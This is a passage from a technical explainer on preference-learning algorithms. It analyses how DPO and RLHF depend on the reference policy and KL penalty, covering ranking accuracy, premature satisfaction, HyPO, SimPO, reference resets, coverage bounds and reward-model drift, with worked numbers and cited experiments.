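Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the difference between the two rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing the best policy's probability for one answer by its probability for the other cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive for both RLHF and DPO:

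$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let the reference's bias towards the worse answer, $c$, be the worse answer's log-probability under the reference minus the better answer's. The better answer ends up more probable than the worse one only if $p > \sigma(\beta c)$.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer a probability of 0.01 and a bad one 0.60, making the bad one 60 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy favors the good answer if more than about 60% of raters prefer it. At β = 1, that takes more than about 98%. If 70% of raters prefer the good answer, the ideal policy makes it about 80 times as likely as the bad one at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 the bad answer remains about 26 times as likely as the good one.

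Long answers raise the threshold because small differences in the log-probability of each token add up. If each token of a 500-token answer is about 10% less probable than the corresponding token of the other answer, the whole answer's log-probability is about 50 lower.

| Reference's bias towards the worse answer | Agreement needed at β = 0.02 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times as likely ($c \approx 4.1$) | 52% | 60% | 98.4% |
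| Log-probability 50 higher ($c = 50$) | 73% | 99.3% | practically 100% |

The first column of percentages uses a value from the range that worked best for InstructGPT. Real preferences are rarely as one-sided as 99%, and random mistakes by judges pull the recorded share closer to 50%, which gives the reference policy more influence over the result.

These thresholds apply to two particular strings. A good long answer usually has many near-equivalent wordings, each with a tiny probability. If they all earn the same reward, the formula also applies to their total probability, which may be quite high. The SFT model may therefore be closer to giving the better kind of answer than a 50-point gap between two strings suggests.

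The worst case is a reference that gives hardly any probability to the whole kind of answer that the reward favours. Cha and Cho tested this with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output and tends to lose the larger model's rarer behaviours. They first used a toy problem in which the answers were points on a plane, grouped in eight clusters, with the highest reward in one cluster. One reference covered six clusters and another, distilled from it, covered three or four. Over 20 runs, training from the broader reference and then distilling gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first. The pattern held for RLHF and DPO, and extra training did not close the gap.

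Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with small language models. The broader reference was a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, and the narrower one was a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it. The rewards and preferences came from a third model's likelihoods. Aligning the larger model first again gave higher rewards. But in both experiments the reference was also the starting model, and the language models differed in size. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the training order Cha and Cho recommend than for the penalty as the cause.

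### Rankings that training leaves wrong

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a trained model gives the answer raters preferred at least as high a probability as the one they rejected. DPO instead trains how far each probability moves relative to the reference policy. A model can therefore improve on DPO's measure for every pair while still giving the rejected answer the higher probability.

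Their theorem states how far training must go to prevent this. A model ranks a pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The right-hand side is the negative logarithm of the majority needed in the ideal case. Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.693 because the model starts out identical to the reference. For the pair with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.60, the loss has to fall to about 0.51 at β = 0.1 and to 0.017 at β = 1. For the long answer with the 50-point deficit, it has to fall to 0.0067 even at β = 0.1, about a hundredth of its starting value. The average loss over a dataset can fall substantially while such pairs stay in the wrong order.

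Open preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets that Chen and colleagues tested, but 75% to 80% on one synthetic dataset. DPO hardly changed the models' ranking scores on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, which each have several human votes. Zephyr scored 41.5% after SFT and 42.1% after DPO, and Tülu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%.

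Scores below 50% are partly due to answer length. Preferred answers are usually longer, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raised the preference-tuned models' scores on these pairs to 53% or 54%.

Chen and colleagues compared these scores with what perfect optimisation would achieve, which they calculated from the formula for $\pi^*$ and the recorded votes. The models fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points. The upper figure is probably too high. The ideal score depends on β, so they took the median over five values from 0.01 to 10. They also treated a unanimous vote by four raters as 99.9% agreement, but an answer that 80% of people prefer would win all four votes 41% of the time.

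Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Hong and colleagues used. When Pythia reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model had widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones, as the theorem would predict. Fine-tuning base models on the preferred answers did little to improve their ranking accuracy, so more SFT did not solve the problem.

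The researchers say they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. A model could learn to classify every pair in a dataset correctly and still write badly. When they trained Pythia with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate (judged by GPT-4 on 500 prompts) both rose at first, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A low ranking accuracy therefore shows that the reference model's ordering of particular texts survives training, but it does not measure how good the trained model's own answers have become.

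### Premature satisfaction

The same effect appears in the size of DPO's training steps. Let the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and let the reference margin $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by β and by a weight

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

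which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, point out that the weight can become small before the preferred answer is ahead. They call this premature satisfaction.

In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has reached −1. The rejected answer was about 20 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference and is still 2.7 times as likely under the policy. The relative margin is already 2, so the pair's weight has fallen to 0.119. A loss that ignored the reference would give the pair a weight of 0.731, about six times as much.

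Whether to call this "premature" depends on the aim of training. If 88% of raters prefer the better answer, the formula for $\pi^*$ at β = 1 gives the ideal policy a margin of −1. At that margin, DPO has reached the optimum of its objective even though the worse answer is still ahead, so any fault lies in the penalty.

The example also depends on β. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their controlled comparison. At that value, the same two margins would give a weight of 0.495, barely below the starting value. The weight would fall to 0.119 only if the margins were a hundred times as wide, which is likely only for long answers.

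The problem could affect many pairs, though. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins for the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons, under three versions of Llama 3 8B. Stronger references gave the rejected answer the higher probability less often, but even a reference trained on preferences favored the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues didn't adjust for length, so some margins are probably negative just because the preferred answer was longer.

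Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, changes one term in the DPO loss. It replaces the reference margin with $\max\{0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$, so the margin is unchanged when the reference policy favours the preferred answer and becomes zero when it favours the rejected one. In the example, this raises the weight back to 0.731.

The controlled comparison used Llama 3 8B models trained from the same SFT checkpoint with identical settings. The DPO model ordered 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly, and the HyPO model ordered 60.4% correctly. Adding an SFT loss to DPO is a more obvious way to raise the probability of the preferred answers, but it increased the share of correctly ordered pairs only to 56.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers to a set of instructions, the HyPO model beat the DPO model 55.9% of the time.

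Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but for a method that combines clipping with a stronger reference, already trained on preferences, and a fixed extra margin that the preferred answer has to clear. When they removed both additions from the Llama 3 models, about half of the advantage over DPO remained, so clipping helps by itself but accounts for only part of the improvement.

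Clipping is a disadvantage when the preference label is wrong. If the reference policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer because that answer is better, standard DPO limits how much the model learns from the wrong label. HyPO's clipping removes that limit, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify such noise.

### What the anchor protects

The main argument for having a reference is that it protects against bad feedback, a benefit Stiennon and colleagues described, though the penalty also stabilises training. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how this protection works. Suppose the reference gives a garbled answer a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it three points above ordinary answers. At β = 1, the ideal policy writes the garbled answer about twice in 100 million attempts. At β = 0.1, the answer's probability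 relative to ordinary answers is multiplied by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, so the policy writes almost nothing else.

At the same β of 0.1, the good answer with a reference probability of 0.01 needed only a 60% majority. An intermediate β can separate the two cases. At 0.3, the garbled answer appears about once in 45,000 attempts, and the good answer needs a majority of about 77%. This works only because the garbled answer is much rarer under the reference. The penalty uses no other information to distinguish good improbable answers from bad ones, so it protects poorly when SFT has made some good answers as rare as bad ones.

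Experiments on β fit this trade-off. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B with DPO at different values of β. Weakening the penalty generally improved their AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, but only up to a point. When Chen and colleagues saw win rate decline late in training, the model's weights were also moving far from the reference, while its loss on held-out pairs was still falling. They suspect that pushing the responses in each pair apart had begun to damage the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

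### Training without a reference

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference from the loss altogether. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is a target margin. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many such losses, lists three differences between SimPO and DPO: the missing reference, the division by length and the margin. β no longer weights a KL penalty, so its values look very different. Yuan and colleagues tried 2 and 10 for SimPO, against 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. In a 200-token answer, dividing SimPO's values by the length multiplies each token's log-probability by only 0.01 and 0.05.

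Without a reference policy, premature satisfaction can't arise in the same form, because the weight on a pair depends only on the model's current scores. *SimPO* (2024) presents the match between its training reward and the likelihood used in generation as a central advantage, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that DPO often lacks this match. The match is inexact, however, because SimPO ranks answers by average log-probability, whereas a model samples complete answers according to their total log-probability. Chen and colleagues note that there is no clear way to sample from the length-adjusted likelihood, which makes a correct ranking on that scale hard to interpret.

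Dropping the reference from the loss removes the penalty that grows as the model drifts from it, but the SFT stage still constrains the model. Training begins from the SFT weights, and a small learning rate and a single pass over the data keep the model from moving far.

Yuan and colleagues compared the approaches on two model families. In the "base" settings they ran SFT themselves before training on preferences, and in the "instruct" settings they started from the developers' finished assistants. The figures are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for answer length. TR-DPO is a form of DPO that updates the reference during training, and the HyPO column gives results for the full recipe.

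| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

Every alternative to the fixed reference beat plain DPO in this comparison. SimPO did better than TR-DPO on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama 3, so the results don't show that removing the reference is generally better than updating it. HyPO's lead is hard to attribute to its treatment of the reference, because its reference was a model already trained with SimPO.

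Loosening the tie to the reference policy also lowered the same models' scores on some ordinary benchmarks. In three of the four settings, both SimPO and HyPO scored below DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 74.8% before preference training, 73.5% after DPO, 71.3% after SimPO and 70.3% after HyPO. Averages over six benchmarks were much closer, and HyPO's exceeded DPO's in three settings. An automatic judge of style and helpfulness would not necessarily detect a small loss of mathematical skill.

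### Updating the reference

TR-DPO, or trust-region DPO, keeps a reference but moves it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the motive: as the model improves, its distance from a fixed reference grows until the penalty dominates and progress stops. Every so many steps, TR-DPO therefore blends the current model into the reference:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow a\,\pi_\theta + (1-a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

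A full reset, in which the current model becomes the reference, corresponds to $a = 1$. In the example of premature satisfaction, a reset when the policy margin is −1 would make the reference margin −1 too. The relative margin would return to zero and the weight to one half, so training would resume pushing the preferred answer upwards.

Researchers use the same device in reinforcement learning, where, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty can outgrow the reward after enough steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse what repeated resets achieve. Their results concern reinforcement learning with a given reward, so they bear on RLHF only in so far as the reward model is right. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and training finds the exact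 optimum between resets, the policy after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the earlier example, the majority the good answer needs would fall from about 98% to about 60%.

Resetting the reference policy makes training easier, even if a smaller fixed β leads to the same final policy. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model finds the best answer at least once in six attempts, on average. With a fixed reference, the final policy can come close to the best reward only if the penalty is weak. But training with such a weak penalty first makes the best answer exponentially rarer, even as the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients. With resets, each round can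 use a strong penalty that keeps the model near its latest version, and the number of steps grows only polynomially as the allowed gap from the best reward shrinks.

Huang and colleagues constructed their fixed-reference example to show what can go wrong, and their complete guarantees cover a simplified model that learns only weights on fixed features. But the theory fits practice. They note that the procedures used to train DeepSeek and Kimi, two families of Chinese models known for reasoning, reset the reference periodically.

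Measured gains from updating the reference model vary widely. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, TR-DPO beat DPO by 1.4 to 7.5 points. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compared a slowly moving reference with a frozen one in its own variant of DPO. The moving reference raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on each of two tasks, from 62.4% to 62.8% on GSM8K and from 44.7% to 45.1% on open questions, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a strong, well-aligned reference can improve DPO considerably. How much an update helps may therefore depend on whether the newer model is a better reference.

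Each reset also weakens the anchor's protection against errors in the reward. The sum in the exponent accumulates these errors along with genuine quality, so after ten rounds at β = 1 the garbled answer from the earlier example would have taken over, just as it did at β = 0.1. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes the related point that, with noisy preference data, updates can keep going in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor. This matters little with an exact checker, but in preference learning, developers who reset the reference need fresh comparisons of the model's current answers so that judges can reject what the old reward model overrated.

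## Why answers the model rarely produces are hard to reinforce

The best policy under the KL penalty is a useful target only if training can find it. The standard procedure trains on answers that the SFT model wrote. If the SFT model rarely does something good, such as pointing out that a question rests on a false premise, judges have few chances to prefer it.

### How often a rare answer reaches a judge

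Suppose the SFT model shows a behaviour in one answer out of 1,000. Developers sample two answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and people compare them. About 20 of the 20,000 answers show the behaviour, and nearly all of these are paired with an answer that doesn't. Only about 0.2% of the comparisons provide evidence of whether people like the behaviour. Even if people prefer it 70% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that they choose it in no more than 10 of 20 comparisons. The reward model also has to learn this preference while fitting almost 10,000 comparisons about other things.

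Sampling more answers per prompt helps, but slowly. If each answer independently shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, that chance is 0.4% with four samples and 63% with 1,000. Four is the fewest answers that InstructGPT's contractors ranked for a prompt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can reinforce rarer answers because a program can check 1,000 answers to every prompt, which is more than people can rank.

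Reinforcement learning is slow to raise the probability of rare answers even when the reward is exact. Suppose one answer earns 1 point and all others earn 0, and treat each answer as a single token. If the model gives the good answer with probability $p$, reinforcement learning raises that answer's logit on average in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. SFT on a demonstration of the same answer raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001, so its update is largest for the answers the model rarely gives.

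*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested this with a checkable reward, given only for writing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B wrote it about 3.5% of the time at the start and learned it after about 40 training steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but the researchers changed the starting probability directly as well. Models fine-tuned on the quotation beforehand learned quickly, while models trained to avoid it never produced it and so never earned a reward.

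Partial credit can remove this obstacle. Clay and colleagues report that models could learn behaviours with a negligible starting probability when the reward depended on how many edits separated an answer from the quotation, provided the partial credit was accurate. Reward models also give graded scores, so a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as thoroughness, could grow in small steps, each common enough to sample. This works only if the behaviour has intermediate forms and the reward model scores them correctly.

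### Measuring coverage

Theorists summarise these difficulties with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the target policy and its probability under the reference policy:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the target policy gives half its probability to an answer that the reference produces once in 1,000 attempts, the coefficient $C$ is at least 500. Rejection sampling can imitate the target policy exactly by drawing answers from the reference and discarding some at random, but it needs $C$ draws on average for each answer it keeps.

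The KL penalty affects $C$ because it determines the target policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the formula for the best policy implies that $C$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$, this limit is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) allows the target to differ more from the original model, which may make it harder to reach by sampling.

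Because $C$ depends on the single worst-covered string, however, it can be enormous even when the model often writes equivalent answers.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF, even though both methods have the same ideal policy. Global coverage means that, for every policy training could produce, the ratio of that policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's stays below a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

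Their counterexample for DPO has three possible answers, and the reference policy never writes the third. The comparisons therefore include only the first two. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an answer's reward. Suppose the trained policy underestimates the true reward $r$ of both answers by the same small amount $\delta$:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)} = r(y_i) - \delta, \qquad i = 1, 2$$

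The best policy satisfies this equation with $\delta = 0$ (taking the normalising constant as 1), and its probabilities for the two answers add up to one. The trained policy's probabilities for them add up to only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$, and the third answer gets the rest, which is almost 10% when $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The KL divergence from the reference is now infinite, so the objective is minus infinity. But the DPO loss is unchanged, because it depends on the difference between the two rewards, where $\delta$ cancels.

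RLHF avoids this failure because it estimates the KL penalty on answers that the model generates during training, so a model that started generating the third answer would be penalized. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, so the RLHF policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and the RLHF policy must do at least as well as the reference on the full objective. The RLHF policy's penalty is therefore at most $2R'$, which means its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$.

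Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers. The shortfalls from the best value of the objective are then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The practical difference may be smaller than the theorems imply. A softmax never gives an answer zero probability, so global coverage always holds with some constant, though that constant may be extremely large. The local constant can be exponentially large too. The RLHF guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward, so it doesn't show that sampling will ever produce a rare good answer.

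In the counterexample, the third answer's probability can move independently of the others, but related answers in a neural network share features. Song and colleagues give a second example, in which shared features help DPO. Three answers start out equally likely and have a low, middle and high level of some feature, and judges never see the high one. If judges prefer the middle answer to the low one, training raises the weight on the feature. When the middle answer is 2.7 times as likely as the low one, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared answers have lost probability to the high one, which improves the model only if quality keeps rising with the feature.

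An experiment tested this explanation with a hybrid method, which adds to DPO a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled answers from the model being trained. The task was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Pythia 2.8B, the hybrid raised the win rate over plain DPO from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from the reference from 69 to 49. With Pythia 1.4B, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, a modest gain given standard deviations of about 2.5 points across three runs. The hybrid's win rate remained below published results for PPO. These results support the claim that DPO drifts where its comparisons don't constrain it, but coverage wasn't varied, so they don't show whether DPO needs coverage.

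### Searching for rare answers

An algorithm could also look for rare answers deliberately. Earlier theory had shown that this can keep the number of scored answers small even when coverage is poor. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count sampled answers separately from those sent for scoring. They prove that the number of samples, and hence the running time, still depends on coverage.

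Their theorem covers models in which training adjusts only the weights on $d$ fixed features of an answer. It assumes that this family contains the best policy, that rewards span a range of about 1, and that an algorithm can learn an answer's features only by sampling it. Consider any algorithm that works on all such problems with $M$ possible answers and a coverage coefficient of at most $C$. In the worst case, it must either have at least $M/8$ answers scored or draw a number of samples of order at least

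$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\ e^{1/(2\beta)},\ C\right\}$$

The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer that the reference policy rarely produces. Sampling from adjusted versions of the model helps only if the adjustment already points almost exactly towards that answer, and finding this direction by trial and error takes exponentially many attempts in $d$. The alternative is to sample from the reference policy until the answer appears, which takes about $C$ samples.

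Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that nearly matches this limit. It draws many pairs of answers from the reference model but requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of pairs already scored. The number of samples it draws grows in proportion to $C$, but the number of answers it needs scored doesn't depend on $C$ and grows polynomially with $d$, $1/\beta$ and the required accuracy.

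The researchers say their algorithms extend to preference learning. Using many samples but few judgements suits this setting because human judgements are far more expensive than samples. For a behaviour with a probability of 0.001, a computer could sample thousands of answers and show judges only the unusual ones. However, the finished policy still needs up to about $C$ samples from the reference model for every answer it gives.

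Exploring step by step can reduce the number of samples needed, under a further assumption about the best policy, because the number then depends on token-level coverage instead of coverage of whole answers. If a good answer requires ten choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.001, but each correct choice is easy to sample.

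Ordinary preference learning can gain something simply by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed DPO with a fresh batch of on-policy pairs after each update. They too assume fixed features and a best policy within the model's reach, along with judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model and some technical conditions on coverage. Their version of $C$ measures how well policies near the target cover its features. Let $R$ be a bound on the distance between the starting weights and the target's weights, and $\epsilon$ the distance that training is allowed to leave. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the number of comparisons needed is

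$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right\}$$

For $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give 100,000 comparisons from the SFT model in the worst case, or about 3,400 with fresh batches. Fresh batches require fewer because each successful update makes good answers more common in the next batch. Both methods still need on the order of $C$ comparisons before learning begins.

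### Low loss does not ensure coverage

Developers can't judge an SFT model's coverage from its loss on held-out demonstrations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why with a finer measure than the coefficient $C$. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution of demonstrated answers and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

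The measure of coverage is the share of demonstrated answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the demonstrators are, so a lower value means better coverage. The researchers prove that this measure closely tracks the success of best-of-$N$ sampling, which means generating $N$ answers from a model and keeping the one that scores highest on a known reward. They are less sure what reinforcement learning strictly requires.

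The SFT loss, cross-entropy, depends on the average logarithm of the ratio in this formula, so it can be low even when the model makes some good answers far too rare. For example, one model might give half its probability to bad answers and divide the rest among the good answers in the right proportions. Every good answer is then half as likely as it should be, which adds 0.69 to the lowest possible loss. A second model might produce no bad answers but make a tenth of the good answers 1,000 times too rare, which adds only 0.60. The second model has the lower loss, but 100 samples from it would almost never include an answer from that tenth.

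For any $N \ge e$, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

and that the worst case comes close to this bound. The divergence is the excess loss over the whole answer, so it tends to grow with length. An excess of only 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee that at most a tenth of answers are uncovered, $N$ would have to be about $e^{101}$, far more samples than anyone could draw. Coverage may in fact be good in such a case, but the loss can't confirm it.

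Coverage can worsen while loss falls. The researchers fine-tuned a small transformer to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the training examples the demonstrated path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained a clue to which rule applied, but the clue was too hard for the model to use. If a model in this position gives each path a probability of one half, its average loss is 0.69. Changing the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.33, but the right path in the less common class then appears once in ten attempts instead of once in two. In the experiment, the divergence from the demonstrations kept falling, while coverage improved until midway through training and then worsened. Every batch contained new examples, so the model wasn't just memorising repeated ones.

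The paper's main theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrators' distribution exactly and that training finds the model with the lowest loss on $n$ demonstrations. For a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates and $N \ge 8$, the result is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n\log N} + \frac{\log(m_N/\delta)}{n}$$

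where $m_N$ is the number of groups that remain after merging models whose log-probabilities differ by less than a constant times $\log N$. Unlike the bound based on KL divergence, this one has no term that necessarily grows with the length of the answer. SFT on enough demonstrations can therefore provide good coverage of what the demonstrators do. It promises nothing about good answers that they never give.

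Chen, Huang and colleagues also suggest a better way to choose between checkpoints than comparing their losses. A developer compares each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out demonstrations to which the other checkpoint gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The developer then picks the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, checkpoints chosen this way had higher pass@$N$ than those chosen by KL divergence. These tests used checkable answers, but the method might also help in choosing a starting point for preference learning.

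### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

When reinforcement learning does reach answers unlike the SFT model's, the reward model may score them wrongly because its training pairs contained few like them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that collecting more pairs from the SFT model wouldn't solve this. A reward model generally can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in its data. Even with unlimited data, that approximation may be poor for the answers the policy writes later.

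In a toy illustration, answers are points on a plane and a very small neural network estimates the reward. The network ranked points accurately in the region where the starting policy sampled them. As the policy moved away from that region, the network became less accurate, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

Their remedy is to refit the reward model during training on the same labelled pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy $\pi$ has become more likely to write:

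$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

On the TL;DR dataset, summaries from a Pythia 1B model trained with PPO beat the dataset's own summaries 62.9% of the time, and two refits raised this to 73.6%. A larger reward model, rather than people, provided the labels and judged the final summaries. With GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, the refits raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

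Much of this gain probably came from making the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues also did at each refit. In a single-run comparison, that step alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them from varying too widely, so a pair with a weight of a billion counted at most about 2% more than a pair with a weight of one. The results are therefore weak evidence that reweighting itself helps.

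Reweighting can't supply information about kinds of answers that appear in none of the pairs. The researchers' error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, which is high when the SFT model rarely produces the new policy's answers. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises developers to watch for answers with unusually high scores but little independent support, and to evaluate the trained model with tests other than the reward model.

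### Comparisons between other models' answers

Developers can avoid the SFT model's limits by comparing answers from other models, as OLMo 3's developers did for some of their pairs. If another model shows the desired behaviour in 30% of its answers, two samples for each of 10,000 prompts contain about 6,000 instances, compared with 20 from the SFT model. About 4,200 of the pairs contain one answer with the behaviour and one without it. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for fixed datasets then depends on the coverage of the model that generated the pairs instead of the SFT model's coverage.

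The drawback is that the pairs may not match what the model being trained writes. They may not include its habitual mistakes, in which case no comparison discourages those mistakes. Both answers in a pair may also be very improbable under the reference policy. DPO can then make the preferred answer much more likely than the rejected one while both remain too rare to appear in use. Such training helps only if its effects carry over to answers the model does write, as they did in the example with shared features.

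*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) warns that SFT on demonstrations the model would rarely write can also shift probability away from behaviours it learned earlier. This risk plausibly extends beyond SFT to any preference loss that strongly raises the probability of such answers.

The size of the mismatch affects results enough that *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats it as a setting to tune for each algorithm. The experiments used either the dataset's own pairs or new pairs sampled from the model before training, with and without an initial round of SFT on the preferred answers. The paper notes that this SFT round can be advisable when the pairs don't come from the model. It makes the preferred answers more probable before preference training begins, though it can also make the rejected ones more probable.

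## How too much fine-tuning makes later training less effective

A model can score better after SFT and still end up worse after reinforcement learning. Its score after SFT mostly reflects the answers it gives most often, while later training depends on the other answers it sometimes gives and on how readily its weights respond to feedback. Long SFT can make those other answers rarer and the weights less responsive. Nearly all the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics and code. The few direct tests with preference learning have given less consistent results.

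### Entropy and the size of a training step

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At one position in an answer it is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

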